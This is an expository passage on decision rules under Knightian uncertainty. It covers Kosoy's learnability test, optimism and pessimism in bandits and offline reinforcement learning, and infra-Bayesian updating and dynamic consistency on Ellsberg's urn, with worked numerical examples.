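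The agent can still use expected value to average over its hypotheses. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the classical theorem that if a countable class of environments is learnable, a Bayes-optimal agent learns it from any prior with some weight on every environment. For a finite class, the same argument works for any rule D if the agent minimises its average shortfall, weighted by the prior. If some family of policies makes every shortfall vanish, the smallest possible average vanishes too. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 can have a shortfall of at most 100 times the average, so its shortfall must also vanish.

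### Rules that pass

A learning agent can follow maximin for hypotheses with finitely many states if it can always get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. Kosoy says that weaker conditions that also rule out traps are enough, such as the agent always being able to force a return to its starting state.

The Hurwicz rule also passes, for every weight t. For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between Safe, which is worth 4 in each round, and Gamble, which is worth 0 or 10 depending on whether the environment uses P1 or P2 in that round. Always choosing Safe scores 4, and always choosing Gamble scores 10 − 10t. The agent can also choose Gamble for as long as its average reward stays above 4, then switch to Safe for good. In the long run this policy averages about 4 at worst and 10 at best, so it scores about 10 − 6t. With t = 0.9, the three scores are 4, 1 and about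 4.6.

This policy is nearly optimal for every t, because no policy can guarantee more than 4 per round or earn more than 10. Such a policy exists for any bandit with a few arms. A standard adversarial bandit algorithm earns almost as much as the best single arm would have over the same rounds. In the worst case, that arm earns at least the maximin value. In the best case, the environment always uses the most favourable distribution for the most promising arm, and the algorithm earns almost the highest reward possible under the hypothesis. So a patient agent does not need to choose a value of t in these problems, although t matters a great deal in a single choice.

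Kosoy thinks another large family of rules also passes, namely all those whose score never falls when the credal set grows. Maximax is one of them. Under such a rule, an extra possibility can only help, so the agent can treat whatever settles the open questions as a collaborator. She does not find these rules very interesting. In the example, an agent that chooses Gamble forever has a perfect maximax score even if it never earns anything. Passing the test means an agent can learn to do well by the rule's own standard, which may be a poor one.

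### A rule that fails

Kosoy states that a rule that adds the worst-case values of two different rewards is not learnable in general. The following example shows how such a rule can be unlearnable even without traps.

In each round, the agent picks fruit from one of two trees. The left tree gives one apple or nothing, and the right tree gives one pear or nothing. Under the hypothesis "left is reliable", the left tree never fails but the right tree may fail in any round. Under "right is reliable", the reverse is true. The rule separately finds the lowest expected number of apples and the lowest expected number of pears per round, then adds the two.

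| Policy | Score if left is reliable | Score if right is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Always right | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Alternate | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |

An agent that knew the hypothesis could score 1 in either case. Both hypotheses allow a world in which neither tree ever fails. To score nearly 1 under "left is reliable", the agent has to choose the left tree almost every time in that world, because the lowest number of pears is 0 whatever it does. Under "right is reliable", it has to choose the right tree almost every time in that same world. It can't do both, so it falls short by at least 1/2 under at least one hypothesis, however patient it is.

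The conflict disappears if the rule uses a single worst case for the total fruit. The agent can start with the left tree and switch permanently if that tree ever fails. If neither tree fails, it gets one apple per round, which is as much as either hypothesis guarantees.

Kosoy also says that the sum of maximin and a rule whose score never falls as the set grows is not learnable in general. The Hurwicz rule is an exception among such sums. It adds a worst case and a best case for the *same* reward, and the agent never has to give up one kind of fruit to secure another.

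### The open problem

Kosoy asks whether any learnable rule is neither a Hurwicz rule nor a rule whose score never falls as the set grows. Such a rule could lead to a useful generalisation of infra-Bayesianism. If there is none, she would count this as a new kind of justification for maximin, since as far as she knows nobody has used learnability as an axiom in decision theory. Appel and Kosoy's paper, Kosoy and Pathak's paper, and the prototype by Aryal and colleagues all use maximin, so they do not settle the question.

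A negative answer would give maximin only limited support, because it would not rule out any Hurwicz weight. Kosoy can rewrite any Hurwicz rule as maximin over a smaller credal set, but this gives no reason to prefer t = 1. The answer would also cover only continuous rules. These are a natural place for Kosoy to start, but an optimal policy can exist under a weaker condition, upper semicontinuity, which allows the score to jump upwards at a limit but not downwards.

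### Minimax regret as a form of maximin

The test does not apply directly to minimax regret because the function D takes as input only the experience that the agent's own policy produces, while regret also depends on how well other policies would have done.

Kosoy answers that minimax regret is a special case of maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function. As the last section showed, maximin over a-measures can express any goal of the form "in each environment θ, earn at least g(θ)". For minimax regret, g(θ) is the most that any policy could earn in θ, minus the regret the agent will accept. If the aim is to do at least as well as some existing policy, g(θ) is what that policy would earn in θ.

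Kosoy extends this with the infinite-reward device from Newcomb's problem. The hypothesis includes a predictor that guesses the agent's policy, and the device makes the agent disregard wrong guesses. The required reward can then depend on the policy. For example, the goal can be a policy that no change of a certain type would improve. The goal can also exclude policies that need too much computation by requiring the maximum reward from them.

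The constants in the a-measures are the weak point of this reduction. For Safe, Hedge and Gamble, the constant for P1 was 6, the gap between the best available values under P2 (10) and P1 (4). Suppose the agent comes to care less about Gamble's prize, so that Gamble is worth only 5 under P2. Hedge is then the best act under P2, at 8, and the constant for P1 falls to 4. The set of a-measures has changed although the agent has learned nothing about P1 or P2. Shah wanted the agent's belief state to reflect reality, and here it clearly reflects the agent's goals too. In a sequential problem, the belief state also has to change with γ, because the best achievable discounted reward depends on γ.

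Kosoy concedes that such a general framework puts few constraints on an agent. It can express goals that no agent can come close to achieving. Suppose an agent has to guess an arbitrary bit in every round and earns 1 for each correct guess. For every sequence of bits, some policy guesses all of them correctly, but an agent can guarantee an average of at most 1/2, by tossing a coin. Its largest regret therefore stays at 1/2 per round. Kosoy sees the framework as a starting point and thinks the real work is to prove which classes of hypotheses agents can learn and how much data and computation they need.

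### Optimism as a way to explore

Optimism and pessimism are more familiar in learning theory as responses to *statistical* uncertainty, where the agent doesn't know some fixed quantity, such as the average reward of a slot machine, but could learn it by collecting data. Knightian uncertainty about what an adversary will do next may remain however much data the agent collects.

A common way to explore is to choose the arm with the highest *upper confidence bound*, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often. A standard bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where T is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm.

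Suppose that after 100 rounds, arm A has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 10. The bonuses are 0.32 for A and 0.96 for B, so the scores are 0.92 and 1.46, and the agent tries B. If B keeps averaging 0.5, its bonus shrinks, and after 44 more tries its score drops below A's and the agent returns to A. An agent that subtracted the bonus instead would give A a score of 0.28 and B a score of −0.46. It would stay with A, and if B were better, it might never find out.

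This kind of optimism corrects itself. Let b be the bonus of the arm the agent plays, and suppose each arm's true average is within its bonus of the observed one. The played arm has the highest upper bound, which is at least the true average of the best arm. Its own true average is at most 2b below its upper bound. The agent therefore loses at most 2b in this round, and every further try makes b smaller. The agent can lose a lot only on an arm it knows little about, and it learns more about that arm by playing it. The maximax agent lacks this correction and chooses Gamble forever.

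### Optimists and pessimists in a world with traps

Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter extended optimism from bandits to much more general environments. In their simplest case, the agent has a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is the true one. It finds the environment in which some policy would earn the most, and follows that policy until an observation contradicts the environment. It then removes that environment from the list and plans again. While nothing contradicts its plan, the agent earns what it predicted, which is at least as much as any policy could earn in the true environment. Each contradiction shortens the list, so there can be only a limited number of them, and the agent's behaviour eventually becomes optimal.

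"Optimal" here means that the agent does as well as it can from its current position, which may already be bad. If an untried lever leads to Heaven in one environment on the list and to Hell in another, the optimist pulls it. Once in Hell, the agent counts as optimal because no policy could do better there.

The agent also depends on the true hypothesis being on its list. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose observations spell out messages in Morse code. The first message promises a long run of rewards if, until some later turn, the agent keeps taking an action that lowers its reward. When the promised reward fails to arrive, a new message offers an apology and another promise. A Bayesian agent can fall for this repeatedly if its prior gives enough weight to each promise being true and very little to any other explanation of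 the message. An optimist can fall for it without such a prior, because it follows whichever surviving hypothesis predicts the most reward.

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Hutter designed a pessimistic agent to avoid irreversible mistakes. The agent ranks its models of the world by their current probability and adds them to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. It then applies maximin to that set. For example, if its models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and the level is 0.9, it uses the first three. If an action would be disastrous under the third model, the agent avoids it even if it is the best action under the first two. Raising the level adds models to the set and makes the agent more cautious.

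Such an agent explores very little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand over control to a mentor, who might be human. They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. They also proved, under an assumption about its models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

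Kosoy points out that Cohen and Hutter's theory and infra-Bayesianism use maximin for different purposes. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability in their proofs, and their agent uses pessimism to avoid traps. Infra-Bayesianism uses pessimism so that it doesn't have to assume realizability, and it mostly doesn't address traps. Cohen agreed that his results were very different, although his agent chooses actions in a similar way. So one agent might need pessimism for both purposes, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

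### Choosing from a fixed dataset

Exploration is impossible if the agent has to choose a policy from data that somebody else has already collected. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, recommend pessimism for this case, as the counterpart of optimism in exploration. Their argument is that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, let f̂(x) be its estimated value, and let x\* be the best option. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, its loss is at most

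min over x of { [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of [ f̂(x) − f(x) ].

The first part is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated, but the second is small only if *no* option is badly overestimated. Suppose the best option is worth 0.8 and has an estimate of 0.7, and one of many bad options is worth 0.2 but has an estimate of 0.75. The agent picks the bad option and loses 0.6. The expression in braces is lowest for the bad option, where it is 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.6. This equals the loss, and nearly all of it comes from the one overestimate.

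A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. Buckman and colleagues scale this penalty from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (the full penalty). If the best policy has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the least certain policy has 0.9, their bound on the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 without pessimism and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 with the full penalty. If every policy has an uncertainty of 0.3, the bound is 0.6 in both cases. Pessimism therefore helps when the data leave much less uncertainty about some good policy than about the rest. Buckman and colleagues argue that this is typical of real tasks, where bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data cover only a few policies well. Their experiments on a gridworld and four simple video games support the theory.

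Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that the usual worst-case standard does not favour pessimism at all. They studied a bandit in which the dataset contains nᵢ rewards from arm i and the agent has to pick one arm. It scores each arm at

(average reward of arm i) + α/√nᵢ

and picks the arm with the highest score. A positive α makes the agent optimistic, a negative α makes it pessimistic, and α = 0 makes it neutral. Xiao and colleagues proved that for any α within a certain range on either side of zero, the largest possible expected loss is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any method can achieve. That loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rewards from the *least* sampled arm. When there is little data on an arm, no method can tell whether it is very good or very bad, and each method is wrong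 in one of the two cases.

The methods still behave very differently on particular problems. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.7 over 10,000 tries and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 4. With α = 1, the scores are 0.71 and 1, so the optimist picks B. With α = −1, they are 0.69 and 0, so the pessimist picks A. The neutral agent also picks A. If B's true average is 0.4, the optimist gets about 0.3 less per try, on average, than it would from A. If B's true average is 0.9, the other two get about 0.2 less than they would from B.

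In general, the pessimist does well if the dataset has plenty of data on at least one good arm. The optimist does well if there is a good arm such that the dataset has plenty of data on every arm worse than it, because the agent can then rule those arms out. The second condition is usually harder to meet. Suppose there are k arms and m of them, chosen at random, have plenty of data. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimist has the better bound on its loss unless these are exactly the m worst arms. With two arms and m = 1, each method is equally likely to have the better bound. With ten arms and m = 5, the pessimist has the better bound in at least 251 cases out of 252. In simulations that measured the actual loss, the pessimist also had the lower loss more often as the number of arms grew.

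This is a good practical argument for pessimism, but it relies on averaging over datasets. It would fail if whoever collected the data had mostly tried bad arms. Xiao and colleagues prove, for two arms with normally distributed rewards, that no method can be close to the best on every problem. A method that leans towards the first arm makes far fewer mistakes when that arm is better, but far more when it is worse. As the dataset grows, every method does arbitrarily worse on some problem than a method that leans towards the better arm.

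Xiao and colleagues do find one criterion that favours pessimism. If the confidence intervals are correct, a pessimist loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best arm. The proof mirrors the one for optimism, where the limit is twice the uncertainty about the arm the agent plays. An explorer can reduce the uncertainty about an arm by playing it, but an agent with a fixed dataset depends on the data already covering the best arm. Xiao and colleagues therefore divide each method's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value. By this measure, the pessimist is optimal up to a logarithmic factor and the other two methods can be arbitrarily worse. They present the result as a description of when pessimism works well, and it does not show that an agent should care about this ratio.

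### When more data would not settle the question

Some datasets combine statistical and Knightian uncertainty. A trial may measure a treatment's effect precisely in one population, while the effect in another could differ by an unknown amount. Economists call this *partial identification*, because even infinite data from the trial would leave a range of possible effects in the other population.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) analyses a large class of these problems, in which the data have normally distributed errors. It shows that every decision rule is admissible, so an agent that only rejects dominated rules can't reject any. A maximin agent has a different problem, since ignoring all the data can be optimal for it.

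Suppose the existing treatment is worth 0 and the new one could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Never adopting the new treatment guarantees 0. Any rule that adopts it after favourable trial results has some chance of adopting it when it is harmful, since the results could be a fluke. The worst-case expected value of such a rule is therefore below 0, so an agent following maximin never adopts the new treatment, however large the trial is.

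Minimax regret does use the data in this case, because never adopting the treatment would lose 1 if the treatment were worth 1. But it may require the agent to randomise. Suppose the trial leaves a range of −0.4 to 0.6 for the effect in the new population. The largest possible regret is 0.4 from adopting the treatment and 0.6 from rejecting it. Adopting it with probability 0.6 reduces the largest regret to 0.24. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that if the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them sometimes randomise. They also identify the one that randomises least often.

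Maximin ignores the trial because it takes the worst case over everything that was possible before the results came in. An agent could narrow its credal set after seeing the results, and adopt the treatment if the lowest effect still in the set was above 0. But it would then abandon the plan that maximin selected before the trial.

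## Can such an agent update on evidence and keep to its plans?

Ellsberg's three-colour urn gives an example, with simpler numbers, of the same conflict between a maximin agent's plan and its later choice. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Let x be the probability of drawing black, so the probability of drawing yellow is 2/3 − x. The credal set contains every x from 0 to 2/3.

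Suppose someone draws a ball, and the agent wins a prize worth 1 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns only that it isn't yellow, and can then bet on red or black for the same prize. Planning to bet on black is equivalent to taking Ellsberg's bet on "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3, while planning to bet on red is equivalent to taking his bet on "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3 at worst. So the agent plans to bet on black.

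It then learns that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + x), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is now worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, so the agent bets on red, reversing its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. (If it can choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, it prefers the toss, which is worth 1/2, but that also departs from the plan.)

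The reversal happens because black and yellow hedge each other. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, and before the news the agent counts both. Afterwards, it still fears an urn with few black balls but no longer counts the prize it would probably have won from it.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that a cleverer way of updating would not remove the conflict. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red, which is worth 1/3, while black is worth 0. If yellow pays, it plans to bet on black. These two plans are the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment. But once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the two games are identical from that point on. An agent that considers only what can still happen must make the same bet in both, so it has to abandon one of its plans.

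Decision theorists call this exclusive attention to what can still happen *consequentialism* (distinct from the moral theory of that name). Together with dynamic consistency, it implies the sure-thing principle. Suppose two acts have the same outcome unless event E occurs. Consequentialism implies that this shared outcome can't affect the agent's preference between the acts once E has occurred. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's earlier preference to agree with the later one, so the shared outcome can't affect the earlier preference either. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, concludes that a theorist can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

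### Enlarging the credal set

One repair keeps consequentialism and restricts the credal set. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, require the set to be *rectangular*. Suppose the agent will learn whether E occurs. Take any three distributions Q, P1 and P2 in the set, and build a new one that gives a state s the probability

Q(E) × P1(s | E) if s is in E, and Q(not E) × P2(s | not E) otherwise.

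The set is rectangular if it always contains the result. The agent can then find the worst case for each answer separately, then the worst probabilities for the answers themselves, and the combined distribution will still be in the set. If information arrives in several rounds, the same condition applies at every round. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent satisfying Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution separately.

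The urn's credal set is not rectangular. With x = 2/3, the ball is certainly not yellow. With x = 0, a ball that is not yellow is certainly red. A rectangular set that contains both distributions must also contain one that combines these two claims and makes red certain. Under the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, "black or yellow" is therefore worth 0, while "red or yellow" is still worth 1/3. As a result, the agent plans to bet on red and later does.

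The agent is now consistent, but it has given up a known 2/3 chance of winning. It knows that a third of the balls are red, yet its enlarged set lets the probability of red range from 1/9 to 1. Epstein and Schneider use a milder example, in which the probability of black ranges from 1/6 to 1/2 (their colours are blue and green). The worst-case chance of winning on "black or yellow" then falls from 2/3 to 4/9, while the chance on "red or yellow" stays at 1/2, so the ranking still flips. They accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in settings like this one.

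They argue in defence that the set an agent uses to evaluate plans need not be the set of distributions it considers possible. The set used to evaluate plans is larger and also reflects the agent's reasoning backwards from its later choices. They also argue that in many problems the rectangular set is the natural one. In one example, a quantity moves up or down by 1 at each step. The resulting set is rectangular because the probability of an upward move can be anywhere in a fixed interval at every step, whatever happened before. A single infra-Bayesian hypothesis about a repeated game has the same structure, because the environment may choose a new distribution in every round. The set generally stops being rectangular once the agent puts weights on several hypotheses and learns which is true.

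Whether a set of probabilities is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If the agent were going to learn whether the ball is red, the original set for the urn would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed and any split of the remaining probability between black and yellow is possible.

Similar restrictions apply to other rules. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) studies agents that value streams of consumption by working backwards. Under a standard monotonicity assumption, adding the same amount of utility in every state cannot change how averse to ambiguity such an agent is. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a condition like rectangularity for a rule that applies a curved function to each distribution's expected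 utility and then averages the results.

### Updating with the plan in mind

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original credal set and give up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, and which ones it updates depends partly on its plan.

When yellow pays 1, the agent plans to bet on black. After the news, it keeps and updates only the distributions that support this plan, which are those that make black at least as likely as red (x is at least 1/3). Black then has a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, so a bet on black is worth 1/2 and a bet on red is worth 1/3. When yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red and keeps the distributions with x at most 1/3. A bet on red is then worth 1/2 and a bet on black is worth 0. In both cases the planned bet is worth more, so the agent carries out its plan.

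An even chance of red and black belongs to both updated sets, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent cannot use that one distribution in both games when the menu is larger. Suppose the agent can also choose an option that pays 0.6 whether the ball is red or black. Beforehand, this option is worth 0.6 if yellow pays 1 and 0.2 if yellow pays nothing, so neither plan changes. After the news, it is worth 0.6 for certain. To keep to its plans, the agent must then value black at 0.6 or more in one game and red at 0.6 or more in the other, and no single set of distributions allows both.

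They prove that the updated set must in general depend on the menu, even if the agent already takes its original plan into account. But the menu can be enough to determine the update without the plan, and options that are worse than another option in every remaining state needn't affect it. If the credal set is rectangular, their most cautious rule gives the same result as updating every distribution separately. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for calculating the update.

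These rules achieve a fairly weak form of consistency. They ensure that no available alternative looks better than the plan when the time comes, but the plan may only tie with an option the agent had thought worse. In the game where yellow pays 1, for instance, betting on black was worth 2/3 before the update described above, and tossing a coin between red and black was worth 1/2. After the update, both are worth 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no maximin agent with an updated credal set can always keep its strict preferences strict, or always preserve its ranking of the options it didn't choose.

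### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism avoids these limits by replacing distributions with a-measures, which pair an unnormalised measure m with a constant b. Let L be 1 in the states that fit the observation and 0 elsewhere, and let g be the reward that the agent's plan would have earned in each state. The update, which Aryal and colleagues implement in their prototype, changes each a-measure as follows:

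(m, b) → (L × m, b + m((1 − L) × g)).

The new measure covers only the states that are still possible. The new constant includes the expected reward from the states the observation has ruled out.

On the urn, each distribution starts with a constant of 0. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the measure has a weight of 1/3 on red and x on black. If yellow pays 1, the constant is 2/3 − x. A bet on black is then worth

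x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3

for every x, and a bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x, or 1/3 at worst. These are the values that the two plans had at the start, so the agent bets on black. If yellow pays nothing, the constant is 0, red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, so it bets on red.

The agent keeps to its plan to bet on black because the constant still includes the chance of yellow, which offsets a low x. Without the constant, the bet would be worth x, which is 0 at worst, and the agent would switch to red.

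The option that pays 0.6 on red or black shows why the measure must stay unnormalised. Suppose yellow pays nothing, so that every constant is 0. Before the observation, a bet on red is worth 1/3, and the 0.6 option is worth 0.6 × (1/3 + x), which is 0.2 at worst. If the agent then rescales each measure so that its weights sum to 1, the 0.6 option is worth 0.6 under all of them, while red is worth only 1/3 at worst, so the agent drops its plan to bet on red. Without the rescaling, the values remain 1/3 and 0.2. The total weight of each measure, 1/3 + x, is the probability that the original distribution gave to the observation, so an agent that normalises each measure separately loses information about how well each distribution predicted what happened.

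The agent can rescale the whole set by a common factor and subtract a common constant without changing the ranking. In the theory, it chooses these so that a reward of 0 in every remaining state is worth 0 and a reward of 1 there is worth 1. In the last example, the common factor is 3, so red becomes worth 1 and the 0.6 option is worth 0.6. If the agent starts with a single distribution, the result is Bayes' rule.

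The proof of dynamic consistency takes one line. Suppose the agent will earn f in the states that are still possible. The updated a-measure values this at

m(L × f) + b + m((1 − L) × g) = m(L × f + (1 − L) × g) + b.

The right side is the value that the original a-measure gave to the complete plan of earning f if the observation occurs and g if it doesn't. Every a-measure gives the same value before and after updating, so the worst case is the same.

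The table compares the three ways of updating in the two games, before any common rescaling.

| Prize on yellow | Bet if not yellow | Value beforehand | Each distribution separately | Plan-dependent | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Black | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The infra-Bayesian update preserves the agent's ranking of all the ways it could continue. Hanany and Klibanoff proved this impossible for maximin over an updated credal set, but the infra-Bayesian update usually produces a belief that is no longer a credal set. Kosoy credits an equivalent rule to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who described beliefs through preferences among acts instead of a-measures. The calculation is fairly simple when the set has finitely many corners, because the update is linear and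 so creates no new ones. On the urn, the agent needs only the a-measures for x = 0 and x = 2/3.

This update can keep an agent on a bad plan as well as a good one, because the constant depends on what the agent would have done in the other branches. An example below shows this happening. The agent therefore has to choose its complete plan well at the start.

### Best-case and Hurwicz rules

A best-case agent also reverses its plans if it updates each distribution separately. When yellow pays nothing, it values a bet on black at 2/3 and a bet on red at 1/3, so it plans to bet on black. After the news, the probability of red can be as high as 1, while the probability of black is still at most 2/3, so the agent switches to red.

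The infra-Bayesian update solves this problem too. The proof above shows that each a-measure gives the same value before and after the observation, whether or not the agent takes the minimum. The maximum therefore also stays the same, as does any weighted mixture of the minimum and maximum. On the urn, the best-case agent continues to value black at 2/3 and red at 1/3. The definition of an infradistribution does need one change, because it normally allows the constant in any a-measure to be raised without limit, which never affects a minimum but would make every maximum infinite.

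Rectangularity also works for a best-case agent, but with a similar drawback. The enlarged set contains a distribution that makes red certain, so the agent values a bet on red at 1 although it knows that only a third of the balls are red.

Rectangularity does not guarantee that an agent using the Hurwicz rule will keep to its plans. Suppose event A may happen, and event B may happen only if A does. The credal set of all distributions over the three possible outcomes is rectangular. With t at 0.5, a plan to bet on B if A happens, for a prize of 1, has an expected value between 0 and 1, so it scores 0.5. A plan to take a certain 0.6 if A happens has an expected value between 0 and 0.6, so it scores 0.3. Once A has happened, the bet still scores 0.5 but the certain payment scores 0.6, so the agent switches. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the scores at 0.5 and 0.3.

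Minimax regret needs separate treatment because it compares each act with the others on the menu. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff extend plan-dependent updating to minimax regret and several other rules. So Shah's conjecture holds up well. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to keep track of the branches it has ruled out, but gives it no reason to prefer a worst-case rule.

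### When consistency forces a single prior

The title of Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, seems to exclude everything in the last three parts. Their theorem, as Hanany and Klibanoff describe it, depends on two assumptions:

- The agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, both before and after it observes any event.
- After event E, the agent prefers continuation f to continuation h exactly when it preferred, beforehand, the complete plan with f on E to the one with h on E. Both plans pay what the agent's chosen act pays if E does not occur.

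The agent therefore has a single probability distribution over states and cares only about the chances an act gives to each outcome. Such an agent need not maximise expected utility, but it can't make the choices people commonly make in Ellsberg's problems.

The infra-Bayesian update satisfies the second assumption exactly, so it must violate the first. Specifically, it violates the axiom that the size of a prize does not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. A maximin agent satisfies this axiom at the start, but not always after an observation. Suppose yellow would have paid 1 and the agent has learned that the ball is not yellow. For a prize of 1, it prefers to bet on black, which is worth 2/3, rather than red, which is worth 1/3 at worst. If the prize is 3 instead, a bet on red is worth 3 × 1/3 + (2/3 − x), which is 1 at worst, and a bet on black is worth 3x + (2/3 − x), which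 is 2/3 at worst. The agent now prefers red, because the larger prize on black no longer matches the prize on yellow, which makes black a poor hedge.

The other repairs weaken the second assumption. Epstein and Schneider require consistency for only one order of information, and Hanany and Klibanoff require it only for the plan the agent actually chose. The theorem is therefore a strong result about agents that want to apply Savage's other axioms afresh in every new situation, but it doesn't show that every dynamically consistent agent has a single prior. Hill (2020) argues that the standard definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict.

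### Should branches that did not happen matter?

The drawback of the infra-Bayesian and plan-dependent updates is that the agent's choices depend on events that it knows did not occur. The effect is extreme when the infra-Bayesian update is applied to the urn. Suppose yellow would have paid 1 and the remaining options pay between 0 and 1. The worst case is then always x = 2/3, so the agent acts as if it were certain that the urn contained no yellow balls. If the evidence is the same but yellow would have paid nothing, the worst case is always x = 0, and the agent acts as if the urn contained no black balls.

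Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider this kind of behaviour irrational. Their test is whether someone would be embarrassed by a choice after seeing an analysis of it, and their main example is about sunk costs. Suppose the agent can pay a fee to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 1. It then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if not, bets on red or black. At a fee of 0.3, paying and planning to bet on black is worth 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37, which is more than the 0.33 from not paying and betting on red. At a fee of 0.4, not paying is better. So an agent that keeps to its plans bets on black if it has paid the fee and on red if it hasn't, even though the fee can't be recovered and doesn't affect what either bet now pays.

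Mark Machina and Edward McClennen had already defended choices like this. Machina argued that an agent without separable preferences never valued each branch in isolation, so it has no reason to start when it reaches one. McClennen argued that an agent can be consistent by letting its earlier choices influence its later ones. On this view, the fee in the sunk-cost example is relevant because it paid for half of a hedge, and the bet on black is the other half.

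The defence is convincing if the agent wants its whole policy to have a guarantee. Suppose it plays the game with a prize on yellow 900 times, returning the ball after each draw. If it always bets on black when the ball is not yellow, it expects to win 600 times whatever the urn contains. If it switches to red each time, it expects to win only 300 times when there are no yellow balls. Switching would win more often if there were many yellow balls, but an agent that wants to protect itself against the worst urn has good reason to choose the first policy. An agent that settled on a complete policy at the start and never updated would make the same choices as one that uses the infra-Bayesian update.

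The defence is weaker as an account of belief. Al-Najjar and Weinstein want beliefs to change only in response to facts, but an infradistribution also changes with the rewards the agent would have earned if it had observed something else. Shah made a similar complaint about belief states. Siniscalchi replies that giving up consequentialism is meant to allow this dependence on the rest of the problem, and that critics who reject it are expressing a preference among models. But he is uneasy that an agent could receive the same information in two problems and perceive different amounts of ambiguity.

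His own solution keeps consequentialism and accepts that preferences may reverse. The agent foresees its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out, as the economist Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s. The agent's beliefs can then depend on evidence alone, but it may prefer not to receive free information.

### Dilation and free information

When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each distribution separately, the probability of red goes from exactly 1/3 to anywhere between 1/3 and 1, so the evidence has made the agent less certain. Learning that the ball is yellow would have reduced the probability of red to 0. *Dilation* is the more troubling case in which every possible answer widens the range. Hill refers to work on it by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman and by James Joyce.

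A standard type of example uses a fair coin and an unrelated event E whose probability p could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent learns only whether the coin "matches" E, meaning that it landed heads and E occurred, or it landed tails and E didn't. The chance of a match is 1/2 whatever p is. Given a match, the probability of heads is

(p/2) / (p/2 + (1 − p)/2) = p,

and given a mismatch it is 1 − p. Either way, a probability of exactly 1/2 becomes a range from 0 to 1.

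The widening makes some sense, because once the agent knows that there was a match, a bet on heads is a bet on E, about which it knows nothing. But it can lead to strange choices. Suppose the agent owns a ticket that pays 1 on heads and can sell it for 0.4. Before learning whether there was a match, a maximin agent values the ticket at 0.5 and keeps it. After either answer, the ticket's worst-case expected value is 0, so the agent sells. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 0.1 not to hear the answer.

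Best-case agents have the opposite problem, because they value the ticket at 1 after either answer. An agent without a ticket would then buy one for 0.9. Before hearing the answer, it considers that purchase a loss of 0.4, so it would pay up to 0.4 to avoid the answer.

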